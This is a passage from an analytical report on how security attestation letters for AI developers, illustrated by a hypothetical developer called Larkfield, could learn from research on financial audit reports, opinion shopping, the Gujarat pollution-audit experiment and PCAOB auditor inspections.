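The result depends on strong assumptions. The certifier is assumed to learn the true quality, announce its fee and disclosure rule in advance, and keep to both. Buyers are assumed to understand the rule and draw the right conclusions. The result also assumes that quality is fixed, which is hard to accept for security, because a developer can improve its defences and will have less reason to do so if nobody can see the difference.

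Auditors also have less freedom than Lizzeri's certifier, since professional standards set most of the wording of an opinion. But the model offers one reason why a single dominant assessor of AI developers might settle for a pass-or-fail letter. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Competition might increase disclosure less in audits, because companies choose their assessor and may not want the most revealing one.

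Product labels fit the model fairly well. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on why certifiers use broad categories, contrasts two American energy labels. The mandatory EnergyGuide label gives a product's energy use and expected cost, whereas the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that the product met a standard. Underwriters Laboratory, which tests products for safety, likewise gives a pass or fail and typically keeps the exact results confidential.

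### What going-concern warnings add

Most companies on large stock markets get standard clean opinions on their accounts, according to *The art of conversation* (Minutti-Meza, 2021), a review of research on audit reports. Auditors can also signal trouble with a going-concern warning, which expresses doubt that the company can keep operating over the next 12 months. This warning can accompany a clean opinion.

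These warnings can be common. In 2025, auditors issued them to 28% of Australian listed companies outside mining and almost half of those in mining, according to an accountants' report covered by Shepparton News. Four years earlier, the shares were one in five outside mining and almost one in three in mining.

A frequent warning can still be informative if the companies that receive it fail more often than the others. Suppose 280 of 1,000 companies get a warning and 20 fail within a year. If 16 of those 20 had a warning, about 6% of warned companies failed, compared with 0.6% of the others, so the warned companies were about ten times as likely to fail. If only 10 of the 20 had a warning, the warned companies were about two and a half times as likely to fail. In both cases, over 90% of the warned companies survived the year.

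It is therefore crucial to know how many companies fail without a warning from their auditor. Famous scandals are a poor guide to this number, because a company that fails after a warning causes less of a scandal. Accountancy Today traces concern about British auditing to listed companies that collapsed after final audit reports with no such warning, and mentions the controversies over the retailer BHS and the contractor Carillion. A fair count would include every failure over several years, whether or not the auditor warned of it.

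Researchers have tested whether auditors' warnings improve forecasts of company failure. Minutti-Meza's review describes an early study by Koh that found warnings to be worse predictors than statistical models based on company accounts. Hopwood and colleagues later found warnings just as good as models that used financial ratios and company size. More recently, Gutierrez and colleagues found that adding warnings to several such models improved their predictions, so auditors seem to notice something that isn't in the published figures.

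The effect on share prices is less clear. Menon and Williams found that shares fell after warnings, but Myers and colleagues attributed most of the American reaction to profit figures released at about the same time. Ogneva and Subramanyam found no reaction in Australia. Investors have often already seen a company's losses by the time an auditor doubts that it will survive.

### The move to longer reports

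After the 2008 financial crisis, many investors wanted more from auditors than a pass or a fail. Minutti-Meza compares them to a car owner who wants to know how the car did on its emissions test relative to other cars, not only that it passed. Regulators responded by making auditors describe the most difficult parts of their work.

Britain moved first, in June 2013, when its audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), told auditors of companies with a premium listing in London to describe the risks of serious error that had most affected the audit. They also had to explain the audit's scope and disclose their materiality threshold, the size of error they thought could affect a reader's decisions. If an auditor set the threshold at £5 million, a reader would know that the clean opinion allowed for smaller errors.

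The IAASB followed in January 2015 with ISA 701, which introduced key audit matters. The auditor picks these from the issues already discussed with the board or audit committee that oversees the audit. By January 2020, 67 jurisdictions had adopted the new reporting standards. In 2017, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, adopted the narrower idea of critical audit matters in its standard AS 3101.

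| | UK rules of 2013 | ISA 701 | AS 3101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor describes | Risks of serious error with the greatest effect on the audit | Matters of most significance in the audit | Matters that relate to material accounts or disclosures and required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement |
| Materiality threshold | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Scope of the audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
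| First financial years covered | Ending from September 2013 | Ending from 15 December 2016 | Ending from 30 June 2019, for the largest companies |

In 2016 the FRC aligned its rules with ISA 701 but kept its own requirements on scope and materiality. For each key audit matter, the auditor explains why it was important and how the audit dealt with it.

Different definitions can produce different reports on the same company. The audit report on Unilever's 2019 accounts under US rules listed two critical audit matters, both about taxes. The report under international rules listed the same two and three more, on revenue, investments in subsidiaries, and intangible assets such as brands. An American who read only the US report might have thought the audit was simpler than it was.

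### How investors responded

Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom*, used the fact that the 2013 rules covered premium-listed companies but not those on AIM, London's market for smaller companies. They followed both groups for two years before the change and two years after it, and compared the changes:

effect = (premium after − premium before) − (AIM after − AIM before)

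Subtracting the change on AIM removes the effect of anything that affected the whole market. The researchers measured how far share prices moved, in either direction, and how heavily investors traded when companies released their annual reports. They found no evidence that the longer reports affected price movements or trading. The reaction also did not depend on a report's length, the number of risks it listed or the materiality threshold.

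In *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?*, Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2022) searched by hand through companies' earlier reports, profit announcements and conference calls, and found that the companies had already disclosed the vast majority of the risks in their expanded audit reports. They also tested and rejected two other explanations, that investors reacted slowly and that auditors described things that had no bearing on a company's value.

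The researchers calculated that their sample would probably have revealed a price movement of 0.187% for each additional risk, which is less than £2 million for a company worth £1 billion. They detected no reaction, so a larger average effect is unlikely, though a few reports could still have surprised investors.

Studies elsewhere have mostly had similar results. Bédard and colleagues (2019), in *Consequences of Expanded Audit Reports*, examined French reports from 2002 to 2011, when auditors had to justify their assessments publicly. They found that these justifications had no significant effect on share prices, trading, fees or audit quality. Liao, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2022), in *Consequences of the Adoption of the Expanded Auditor's Report*, reached a similar conclusion using data from Hong Kong and mainland China.

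In the United States, the PCAOB's *Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2020) covered 2,420 reports from the first year and found no response from investors on average. Its *Further Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2022) extended the count to 11,599 reports and found the same.

In *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters*, Burke, Hoitash and colleagues (2023) predicted which matters each company's auditor would raise, and found limited evidence that share prices fell when the auditor raised an unexpected one. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, because readers learn nothing from a disclosure they could have predicted. *Critical Audit Matters* (2022) linked longer disclosures to more volatile share prices and suggested that investors were misreading the longer disclosures as signs of risk. But complicated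 companies may have both longer disclosures and more volatile shares, so the link doesn't show that the disclosures caused the volatility.

Lenders may get more from the reports than shareholders do. Minutti-Meza's review describes a study by Porumb and colleagues, which found that British borrowers got easier loan terms after the change, particularly if their auditors listed fewer risks. A bank negotiating a large loan has reason to read the whole report and can act on details that would barely affect a share price. A business deciding whether to trust an AI developer with its secrets is in a similar position.

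Longer letters might work better for AI security, because outsiders know much less about a developer's defences than investors know about a listed company's finances. One test of this idea was discouraging. AIM companies, which attract less attention from analysts, had to adopt the longer audit reports in 2017. Gutierrez and colleagues found only a marginal increase in trading when those companies released their annual reports, and the increase disappeared under some other measures. This result may not apply to AI developers, though, because even AIM companies publish full accounts, whereas a developer may publish almost nothing about how it guards its weights.

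### Changes in what companies and auditors did

Disclosure could be useful even if share prices don't move. A company that knows its auditor will write about a difficult estimate might explain the estimate better or make it more carefully. Burke and colleagues found significant changes in the financial statement notes cited in critical audit matters.

The PCAOB's surveys support this. In 2020, 39% of 902 audit partners reported that companies had changed their disclosures because of critical audit matters. In 2021, about a quarter of 920 respondents did. Most of those partners said the companies had added detail or made small changes to wording. In interviews, company finance officers said they had not made significant changes in the first year, so the partners may have been counting some trivial edits.

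These changes could help explain the weak reaction from investors. Suppose an auditor shows a company a draft paragraph about a doubtful contract, and the company adds the same facts to its own notes. Investors then learn about the contract from the company. Researchers looking for news that only the auditor supplied would find none, even though the auditor prompted the disclosure. The auditor's report also comes out with the rest of the annual report, so the effect of any one page is hard to isolate.

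The evidence that audits themselves improved is weaker. Reid and colleagues (2019) studied the British reform and found that abnormal accruals fell. These are parts of reported profit that involve no cash and that a statistical model can't explain, and high levels can be a sign that managers manipulated the figures. Companies also became less likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, and share prices responded more strongly to profit announcements.

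Gutierrez and colleagues found no change in abnormal accruals. They reported that Reid and colleagues' result on accruals depended on the calculation method and the years included, and they could not reproduce the other two results. Abnormal accruals are also an indirect measure of audit quality, so the British evidence is inconclusive.

Only 3% of the audit partners who answered the PCAOB in 2020 said they had changed their audit procedures because they would have to describe critical audit matters. Among partners auditing smaller companies in 2021, the figure was below 1%. The requirement to describe these matters appears to have changed what companies wrote much more often than how auditors tested it.

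Writing about a problem could even make an auditor more lenient. In an experiment by Asbahr and Ruhnke, auditors proposed smaller corrections to an estimate when they were also going to report the estimate as a key audit matter. The researchers suggest that auditors may treat disclosure as a moral licence to accept the figure. Similarly, an assessor who describes Larkfield's weak access logs in the letter might feel less need to insist on better ones.

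### Why the reports fill up with boilerplate

ISA 701 discourages auditors from disclosing what it calls "original information", meaning facts that the company has not made public. An auditor who thinks readers need such a fact may encourage the company to publish it. The PCAOB's rules allow auditors to reveal new facts, but its staff don't expect them to unless their explanation requires it. Auditors also gain little from being frank, since it doesn't bring higher fees and could lead to lawsuits or a quarrel with the client.

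A correct description in an audit report can still convey little. In its report on the 2016 accounts of Carillion, which collapsed in 2018, KPMG listed contract revenue and goodwill (the value that a company records when it pays more for a business than its assets are worth) among its key audit matters. Allegations of irregularities later centred on both, but Minutti-Meza doubts that the wording would have made investors question the company's estimates. Readers could see which areas KPMG had focused on, but not how close the estimates were to being unacceptable.

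Auditors also tend to raise the same topics each year. Kend and Nguyen found that the topics in 2018 were the same as in 2017 for 70% of Australian companies. Some repetition is reasonable, because a builder's contracts, for example, are difficult to value every year. But 19 American audit partners told the PCAOB that they had felt pressure to name at least one critical audit matter when they didn't think any qualified, and seven said that audit committees wanted their companies' critical audit matters to resemble those of others in the industry.

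The average number of critical audit matters at large US companies has also fallen, from 1.69 in the first year to 1.43 in the third. Auditors may have become better at choosing which matters to report, or more practised at leaving things out. The PCAOB surveyed 53 investors in 2022, and 57% had seen a critical audit matter. Most who had read them used them to identify risks, but several asked for less generic language and for the results of the auditor's tests.

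An investor group that advises the PCAOB made the same complaint in January 2026, objecting that American auditors rarely state what they found (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Advisory Group Report Calls for Improved Critical Audit Matters*). Elizabeth Mooney, a former investment professional, had nominated PwC's report on Rolls-Royce as one of the most useful. She praised it for stating that PwC agreed that management's estimates for long-term contracts were materially appropriate. The Center for Audit Quality, an American industry body, advised the PCAOB against a new project on critical audit matters, according to the Center's newsletter (CAQ, 2026).

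In June 2026 Britain's FRC (2026) acknowledged that audit reports had become longer and "often filled with boilerplate language that adds little value". Its new rules remove several standard passages, including those in which auditors state that they have nothing to report. Auditors will also have to give their main observations on each key audit matter where these are relevant to readers. The rules cover financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so most companies' first reports under them will appear in 2028.

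The most contentious change, and the one closest to a security audit, concerns internal controls. Auditors of companies that follow the UK's corporate governance code will have to describe how the company's controls affected the audit and report any very serious weakness. The FRC's *Enhanced Auditor Reporting* (2026) records that 16 respondents opposed the proposal on weaknesses and ten supported at least part of it. Some feared that readers would take silence about weaknesses as assurance that the controls were good. The FRC replied that nobody could reasonably read a report that way, but still explained on its website that the auditor gives no opinion on the controls.

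### What a security reader could use

By Bayes' rule, a sentence in an assessor's letter is informative if a sound company is more likely to get it than an unsound one. "We exercised professional scepticism throughout" is uninformative, because any assessor could write it about any company.

A precise statement of scope is informative. If the letter states that the assessor examined every location where Larkfield keeps weights, including backups and the cloud provider, a company that has forgotten about a copy can't honestly get the same statement. The letter should also explain any change in scope. The FRC's *Extended auditor's reports*, a review of the second year of longer audit reports, found that many investors were disappointed because auditors rarely explained why their approach, materiality threshold or list of risks had changed.

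Materiality is harder to express for security than for accounts. A financial auditor can add up errors in pounds, but one unapproved export could contain all of Larkfield's weights. The assessor could instead explain its rule in words, for example that any unapproved export is material, and that a late account closure is immaterial only if nobody used the account and another control would have stopped a theft. A reader could then work out roughly what problems might exist despite a clean opinion.

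The assessor should also name the judgement it found hardest and explain how it reached its conclusion. For Larkfield, this might be whether the export log was complete. The assessor could write that it compared the log with six months of network records and could account for every large transfer. Readers would learn almost nothing from "Access to model weights was a key audit matter", since everyone expects it.

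Test results are the easiest addition to put a value on. Suppose a sound company's approval control never fails, an unsound company's fails 5% of the time, and the assessor gives a clean opinion only if a random sample of exports contains no failures. A reader who is initially 70% confident that the company is sound should become about 89% confident after a clean opinion based on 25 exports, or about 98% confident if it was based on 60. Readers need the sample size to know how confident to be, and publishing it gives a thief hardly any help.

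A rule against disclosing new information would defeat the purpose of the attestation letter, because Larkfield publishes so little about its security that the assessor could add almost nothing to the opinion. The engagement letter should let the assessor publish specific new facts and let Larkfield object to any that would help a thief. Both sides should agree to these terms before the work begins, when neither knows whether the results will be embarrassing.

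## Opinion shopping and changes of auditor

A developer that expects an embarrassing letter can engage in opinion shopping by looking for a more lenient assessor or pressuring its current one. Every sentence in the resulting letter may be accurate, and the assessor may sincerely believe it, but readers can't tell from the letter how many other assessors would have refused to sign it.

### Ways to shop

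| Method | What Larkfield might do | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|
| Sounding out rivals | Ask three firms how they would treat accounts that stayed open too long, then hire the most relaxed | Nothing |
| Dismissal | Replace the assessor in May, once the tests start going badly | A different signature from last year's |
| Threat of dismissal | Bring up next year's contract while the assessor decides whether an exception is material | Nothing |
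| Narrower scope | Leave out the cloud provider's copy of the weights | A shorter list of sites, if the letter has one |
| Easier criteria | Replace "within a day" with "promptly" in the rule on closing accounts | The new wording, if anyone compares the two years |
| Withholding the report | Receive an adverse opinion and publish nothing | No letter, as if there had been no examination |

A company can also shop for a favorable opinion by keeping a lenient assessor when it knows the others are stricter. This is especially hard to notice because the company doesn't change assessors.

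Most of these actions can be innocent. Larkfield might change assessors because another charges less or knows more about AI, and it might shorten the list of sites because it has closed one.

A developer that promises to get an independent assessment can still shop for a favourable auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised a September 2026 White House accord for asking AI developers to get independent assessments without defining independence. Desai runs Schellman, which would probably gain from stricter rules.

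### Three private attempts

Suppose Larkfield doesn't really meet the criteria, and each assessor has a 20% chance of passing such an unsound company. Larkfield can hire up to three assessors and keep any failures private. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all three fail it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The chance that it gets a clean letter is therefore

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

A sound company that passes 98% of the time hardly benefits from extra attempts, so they mainly help unsound companies and make a clean letter weaker evidence. A customer who was 70% confident in Larkfield beforehand should be 92% confident after a clean letter if companies get one attempt, but only 83% confident if they get three.

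The judgements are unlikely to be fully independent, because assessors use the same criteria and look at much the same records. If assessors always agreed, an unsound company's chance of passing would stay at 20% even with three attempts. Partial agreement is more realistic. Suppose half of unsound companies have obvious weaknesses, which each assessor misses 5% of the time, and half have subtle ones, which each assessor misses 35% of the time. The average chance of passing is still 20% with one attempt, but it rises to 43% with three.

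| Private attempts | Unsound companies that pass, independent judgements | Unsound companies that pass, partly correlated judgements | Confidence after a clean letter, independent judgements | Confidence after a clean letter, partly correlated judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | 36% | 34% | 87% | 87% |
| 3 | 49% | 43% | 83% | 84% |
| 5 | 67% | 56% | 78% | 81% |

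A company that chooses its assessors cleverly can do better than any of these figures. If Larkfield knows that one firm passes everybody, it needs only one attempt. Each time it fails, it also learns which records an assessor will ask for. It could use that knowledge to hide a weakness, though if it repairs the weakness instead, it deserves to pass the second time.

### Why counting switches proves little

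An obvious test for opinion shopping is whether companies change auditors after a bad opinion and then get a better one. Chow and Rice (1982) studied a random sample of companies that report to the SEC and found that they switched more often after a qualified opinion. But the companies did not systematically move to auditors with a record of fewer qualified opinions, and limited results suggested that switching did not lead to more clean opinions. Krishnan (1994) and other American researchers made similar comparisons and concluded that opinion shopping was futile.

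Comparing a company's opinions before and after it changes assessor can easily mislead. Suppose Larkfield got a clean letter last year, but its defences have since deteriorated. Its old assessor now has a 60% chance of modifying the opinion, and a new one has a 40% chance. If Larkfield switches and still gets a modified opinion, shopping appears to have failed, even though switching cut the risk by a third. Conversely, a company whose defences had improved might get a better opinion after switching, and shopping would appear to have worked, even though its old assessor would have given the same opinion.

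Detecting opinion shopping depends on knowing what opinion the company would have received had it made the opposite choice about whether to change auditors. Nobody can observe that opinion, but Lennox (2000) found a way to estimate it in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*

### Lennox's method

The method has two stages. Lennox first fits a model that predicts whether a company will get an unfavourable opinion. The model uses the company's previous opinion, its financial condition and whether it has just changed auditors. It also allows each factor to matter more or less after a change, since a new auditor may react differently to the same problem. The model then gives two probabilities for every company:

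- P₀, the chance of an unfavourable opinion if the company keeps its auditor;
- P₁, the chance if it hires a new one.

One of these describes what the company did, and the other is the estimate for the opposite choice. The second model tests whether the difference helps to predict who switches:

tendency to switch = θ₀ + θ₁ × (P₀ − P₁) + θ₂ × other factors

If θ₁ is positive, companies tend to choose whichever auditor, current or new, is less likely to object. The other factors include the company's size, growth and financial health, which can lead it to change auditors for ordinary reasons.

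Lennox found this pattern among British companies, and then again among US companies in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (2002). The US study applied the same method to 828 dismissals and 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor, from 1996 to 1998. New auditors were stricter than old ones with companies whose last opinion had been favourable, but more lenient with those whose last opinion had been unfavourable.

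Lennox attributed 142 of the dismissals, or 17%, to opinion shopping. In these cases, the new auditor was on average 18 percentage points less likely to give an unfavourable opinion. In the other dismissals, the new auditor was slightly more likely to give one. The two effects roughly cancel out, which explains why earlier researchers who looked at all the changes together saw no improvement.

The 17% is less certain than the overall pattern. Lennox counted a dismissal as shopping whenever P₀ was higher than P₁, so the 142 probably include some companies that would have switched anyway. Of the 163 companies that gave a reason for the dismissal, 55 wanted lower fees. The method also depends on the model capturing the relevant differences between companies that switched and those that stayed, but auditors know things about their clients that researchers cannot see.

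Other evidence suggests that many of the 142 were shopping. The median dismissal in this group came 28 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 85 days for the others. That late in the year, a company has a good idea of what its auditor will conclude, and a new auditor has less time to find problems. Audit committees approved 38% of these dismissals but 65% of the others. Independent members were also more likely to leave committees that disapproved of opinion shopping, because managers removed them or because they didn't want to be associated with the shopping.

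### Later studies

The closest parallel to a security letter is an auditor's opinion on a company's internal controls over financial reporting. An auditor who finds a faulty control has to decide whether it is a "material weakness", which requires an adverse opinion, or a lesser deficiency, which the auditor reports only to managers and the audit committee. Larkfield's assessor made a similar judgement about the two forgotten accounts.

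*Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) applied Lennox's method to auditors' opinions on internal control. It used 11,361 annual observations from 2005 to 2011 of companies that had started the year with one of the Big Four accounting firms as their auditor. The companies tended to stay with their auditor or switch depending on which made an adverse opinion less likely. This effect was strongest where auditors competed closely for clients and among dismissals in the second half of the financial year, though there were only 85 of those. It was weaker when the researchers excluded companies that had moved to smaller auditors.

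Newton and colleagues found no sign that the same companies shopped to avoid going-concern warnings. Choi, Chung, Sonu and Zang studied about 3,560 financially distressed US companies and found that these companies did, according to the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019). The two results may be compatible, because less than 1% of the companies in Newton and colleagues' sample had received a going-concern warning, and companies losing money have much more reason to fear one.

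Choi's team estimated that 57% of the distressed companies shopped, but their method counts any choice to keep or change auditors as shopping if it reduced the predicted chance of a warning. If every company kept its auditor out of habit, and doing so reduced that chance for 57% of them, the method would still classify 57% as shoppers.

Among 142 companies that went bankrupt, 45% of the shoppers had received no warning, compared with 19% of the others. Errors in the accounts were more common only among shoppers that had switched auditors. The researchers suggest that a new auditor gives in more easily because it must keep the client long enough to recover the cost of learning about its business. Shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006, soon after the PCAOB began overseeing auditors, but then returned to its earlier level.

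Changing the partner in charge of an audit may not have the same effect as changing the audit firm. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that Spanish companies shopped successfully for opinions by switching firms, but not by switching partners within a firm. They contrast this with earlier research in China, which found that switching partners did work.

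### The Gujarat experiment

These studies infer shopping from past choices. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, instead ran an experiment that changed how auditors got their work. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute have to hire an auditor to measure their emissions. Factories paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees ($480), often less than the measurements would cost to take, so some auditors were probably making up the results.

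The sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which had four parts:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks;
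- in the second year, auditors whose results were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

To find out how the old system worked, the researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at some of the other factories. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of readings for particles in boiler smoke exceeded the limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

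The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported readings as within the limit about 18 percentage points less often at the factories assigned to them. This suggests that the firms' incentives mattered more than their honesty or skill.

The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to 0.14. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. These factories had the most to lose from an honest auditor because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

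The researchers tested the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments had a separate effect, but everyone in the new system started receiving them at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. For example, without random assignment, an auditor could still win business by being known as lenient, even with some repeat checks.

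### What could transfer to security

Repeat measurements should work well for any control that leaves a record. A second team could draw its own sample of 40 people who left Larkfield and check when their accounts were closed. If the assessor reported no late closures and the second team found six, the assessor would need to explain the difference. This is easier than measuring smoke in one respect, because the logs for January to June will be the same next month if Larkfield protects them from tampering.

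Judgements, such as whether an exception is material, are harder to repeat because two careful assessors may disagree. Accuracy payments would therefore suit factual tests better than opinions. The payments should reward agreement with the repeat test rather than the number of failures found, or assessors would have a reason to exaggerate. Every repeat test gives more outsiders access to sensitive systems, so the second team should see only what it needs.

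A central fund would be simple to set up if every developer had to pay into it. But the drop in pollution depended on a regulator that acted on unfavorable reports. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories. If neither customers nor regulators act on an unfavorable letter, Larkfield might not protect its weights any better, even with more honest assessors.

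### Notices and second opinions

A listed US company that dismisses its financial auditor must announce the change within four business days under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* explains that the rule also covers resignations. The company must also report any disagreements with the auditor during its last two financial years and the months since, according to the SEC's *Changes in and Disagreements with Accountants on Accounting and Financial Disclosure*.

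Under the SEC's *Item 4.01 Changes in Registrant’s Certifying Accountant*, a company that changes auditors must ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account of events, and must disclose a refusal. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the company must file the letter within ten business days of the notice.

These rules don't stop opinion shopping. Lennox found it both in the United States, which had such rules, and in Britain, where companies didn't have to tell the London Stock Exchange when they changed auditors. The rules may still make it less common, because disclosing a disagreement is costly. Lennox cites a 1982 study by Smith and Nichols, which found that share prices fell when companies disclosed one.

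Readers also need to know why an auditor left. When the SEC barred the accounting firm BF Borgers from auditing SEC-reporting companies, every such client had to find a new auditor. The SEC let these companies state that the firm was barred instead of filing a letter from the firm, according to a statement published by Securities Lawyer 101. A count of auditor changes alone would have made them look suspicious.

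Item 4.01 doesn't apply to security assessors, so even a listed developer could replace one without telling anyone. A similar notice for Larkfield would work only if the confidentiality agreement let the former assessor contradict the company in public. The assessor could write that the two disagreed about scope, or about whether an exception was material, without identifying the weak system.

A notice comes too late to prevent Larkfield from asking rival auditors what opinion they would give. For company accounts, PCAOB's *AS 6105* covers an accountant who advises another auditor's client on the type of opinion it might receive, even when pitching for new business. The accountant should ask management for permission to consult the current auditor, who may know facts that the company left out. The standard also discourages written reports on hypothetical transactions. But it covers spoken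 advice only if the accountant concludes that the company will rely on it for a specific decision, so a vague conversation might not be covered.

Disclosure can also help here. An older rule for small companies, *Changes In and Disagreements With Accountants on Accounting and Financial Disclosure* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2007), required a company to disclose whether it had consulted its new auditor about a possible opinion before hiring them. A developer could make the same disclosure about its assessor, though this would reveal nothing about the firms it consulted but didn't hire.

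### Rotation, assignment and fees

Compulsory rotation limits how long an assessor can depend on one client, but it's a weak remedy on its own because the company still chooses the next assessor. Auditors in Gujarat were already limited to three consecutive years with the same factory, and false reports were still common. The PCAOB considered compulsory rotation for auditors of company accounts in 2011 and dropped the idea in 2013. Newton and colleagues cite a former head of the accounting firm Deloitte, who objected that companies could use rotation to disguise opinion shopping. Rotation also means that every few years another group of outsiders learns how a developer protects its weights.

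A more direct solution is for a regulator or an independent body to choose the assessor, so that Larkfield can't hire the most lenient firm or threaten to replace a strict one. Larkfield could still offer the assessor a bribe or lucrative work outside the audit, and it might lobby the body that makes the choice. That body would also have to define the audit's scope, or Larkfield could give a strict assessor very little to examine.

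A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes the most direct financial pressure on an auditor to report a favorable one. The SEC's auditor independence rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualifications of accountants* (2021), prohibit contingent fees and restrict financial ties between auditors and their clients. Illinois's AI law also limits assessors' fees and financial interests. Payment in advance adds a little more protection, because the company can't withhold money while it disputes the findings. Duflo and colleagues mention a 2008 agreement in which New York's attorney general required credit rating agencies to collect their fees upfront.

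But an assessor with a fixed fee may still hope for next year's contract. A three-year appointment that Larkfield could end only for stated reasons would weaken the threat of dismissal, though it would also protect an incompetent assessor. The fee also has to cover the cost of an honest examination. If the examination costs $500,000 and the fee is $200,000, the assessor will have to cut corners whoever pays.

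### A public register of engagements

The best answer to secret attempts is to record every examination before anyone knows the result. Larkfield and its assessor would register their names, the scope, the criteria and the start date. When the work ended, they would record whether the assessor had signed an opinion and, if so, what type. If the assessor had not signed one, each side would give its reason. Readers could then see whether an examination had been abandoned, a report withheld or the scope narrowed.

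Such a register could greatly change how much confidence a customer should place in a pass. In the earlier example, the customer was 70% confident that Larkfield was sound, and assessors passed 98% of sound companies and 20% of unsound ones. If the register shows that Larkfield passed at its first attempt, the customer's confidence should rise to 92%. If it shows one failure followed by a pass, and the two judgements were independent, confidence should fall to 22% unless Larkfield can show what it repaired in between.

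Some examinations end early for innocent reasons, such as a dispute over fees. Suppose this happens to 10% of examinations at sound and unsound companies alike, and companies also abandon every examination they are about to fail. If the register shows only that one examination ended early and the next produced a clean letter, the customer should be about 62% confident that the company is sound. The reason an examination ended early is therefore almost as important as the fact that it did.

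A partial model exists for company accounts. Audit Analytics' *Understanding the Auditor Changes database* describes a commercial database of auditor changes that companies have reported to the SEC since 2000. A security register would have to start earlier in the process, because a failed first examination might never lead to a reported change. It would still miss informal conversations and threats. The register would give thieves little help, since the public letter normally names the assessor.

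### A market with few assessors

Very few firms are likely to have both the technical skill and the security clearances to judge whether a developer could keep out a foreign intelligence service, which limits opinion shopping. If each assessor independently passes an unsound company 20% of the time, a company that can try ten assessors has an 89% chance of getting a clean letter, compared with 36% if it can try only two. Newton and colleagues' finding that shopping was more common in competitive markets is consistent with this.

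Having fewer assessors does not necessarily make assessments better. According to *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market*, some studies link concentrated markets to higher fees and worse audits, while others link competition to opinion shopping. A dominant assessor may also have little reason to improve its methods.

A specialist assessor could depend heavily on each client because there are only a handful of frontier developers to examine. A firm with five equal clients loses 20% of its income when one leaves, compared with 0.1% for a firm with 1,000. The specialist is in a stronger position if Larkfield has no other assessor to turn to, but a single rival willing to sign would be enough to make Larkfield's threat to leave credible. A large accounting firm could better afford to lose Larkfield's security audit, though perhaps not the tax and consulting work Larkfield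 also buys from it.

Random assignment also achieves less in a small market. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment. If there are only three assessors, and one has advised Larkfield on its defences while another works mainly for its closest competitor, only the third may be suitable. In that case Larkfield couldn't shop for an opinion, but no one could replace the assessor if its work was poor.

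## Who checks the auditors

If only one assessor is suitable to examine Larkfield, a poor examination will go unnoticed unless somebody inspects the assessor's working papers, which customers never see. American accounting firms used to inspect one another, but Congress ended that arrangement for the auditors of listed companies after the energy company Enron collapsed.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

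In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million over four years. It filed for bankruptcy less than a month later. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had given the accounts clean opinions. Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then Andersen had lost its clients.

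The big accounting firms tried to catch bad auditors by reviewing each other's quality controls every three years. Deloitte gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a favourable review at about the time Enron failed. Each reviewer knew that a competitor would later review it, which gave it a reason not to be too harsh.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB, a non-profit body, to inspect listed companies' auditors. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves its budget. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so it doesn't depend on audit firms for its income.

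### How the PCAOB inspects an audit firm

Every year, the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies. It inspects the rest at least every three years. Its staff choose most of the audits they examine because they look risky, and some at random (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*). The random choices make it harder for a firm to guess which audit files to perfect.

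Inspectors usually concentrate on the parts of an audit most likely to go wrong, such as the tests of a difficult estimate. They read the working papers and question the people who did the work. If they think the auditor gathered too little evidence, they describe the problem on a comment form and the firm replies. The firm later receives a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it. After the board approves the final version, the firm can still ask the SEC to review a finding before it becomes public.

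The most serious findings go in Part I.A of the report. PCAOB's *2025 inspection report on Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes these as findings from audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The public version explains what the auditor failed to do but doesn't name the company it audited.

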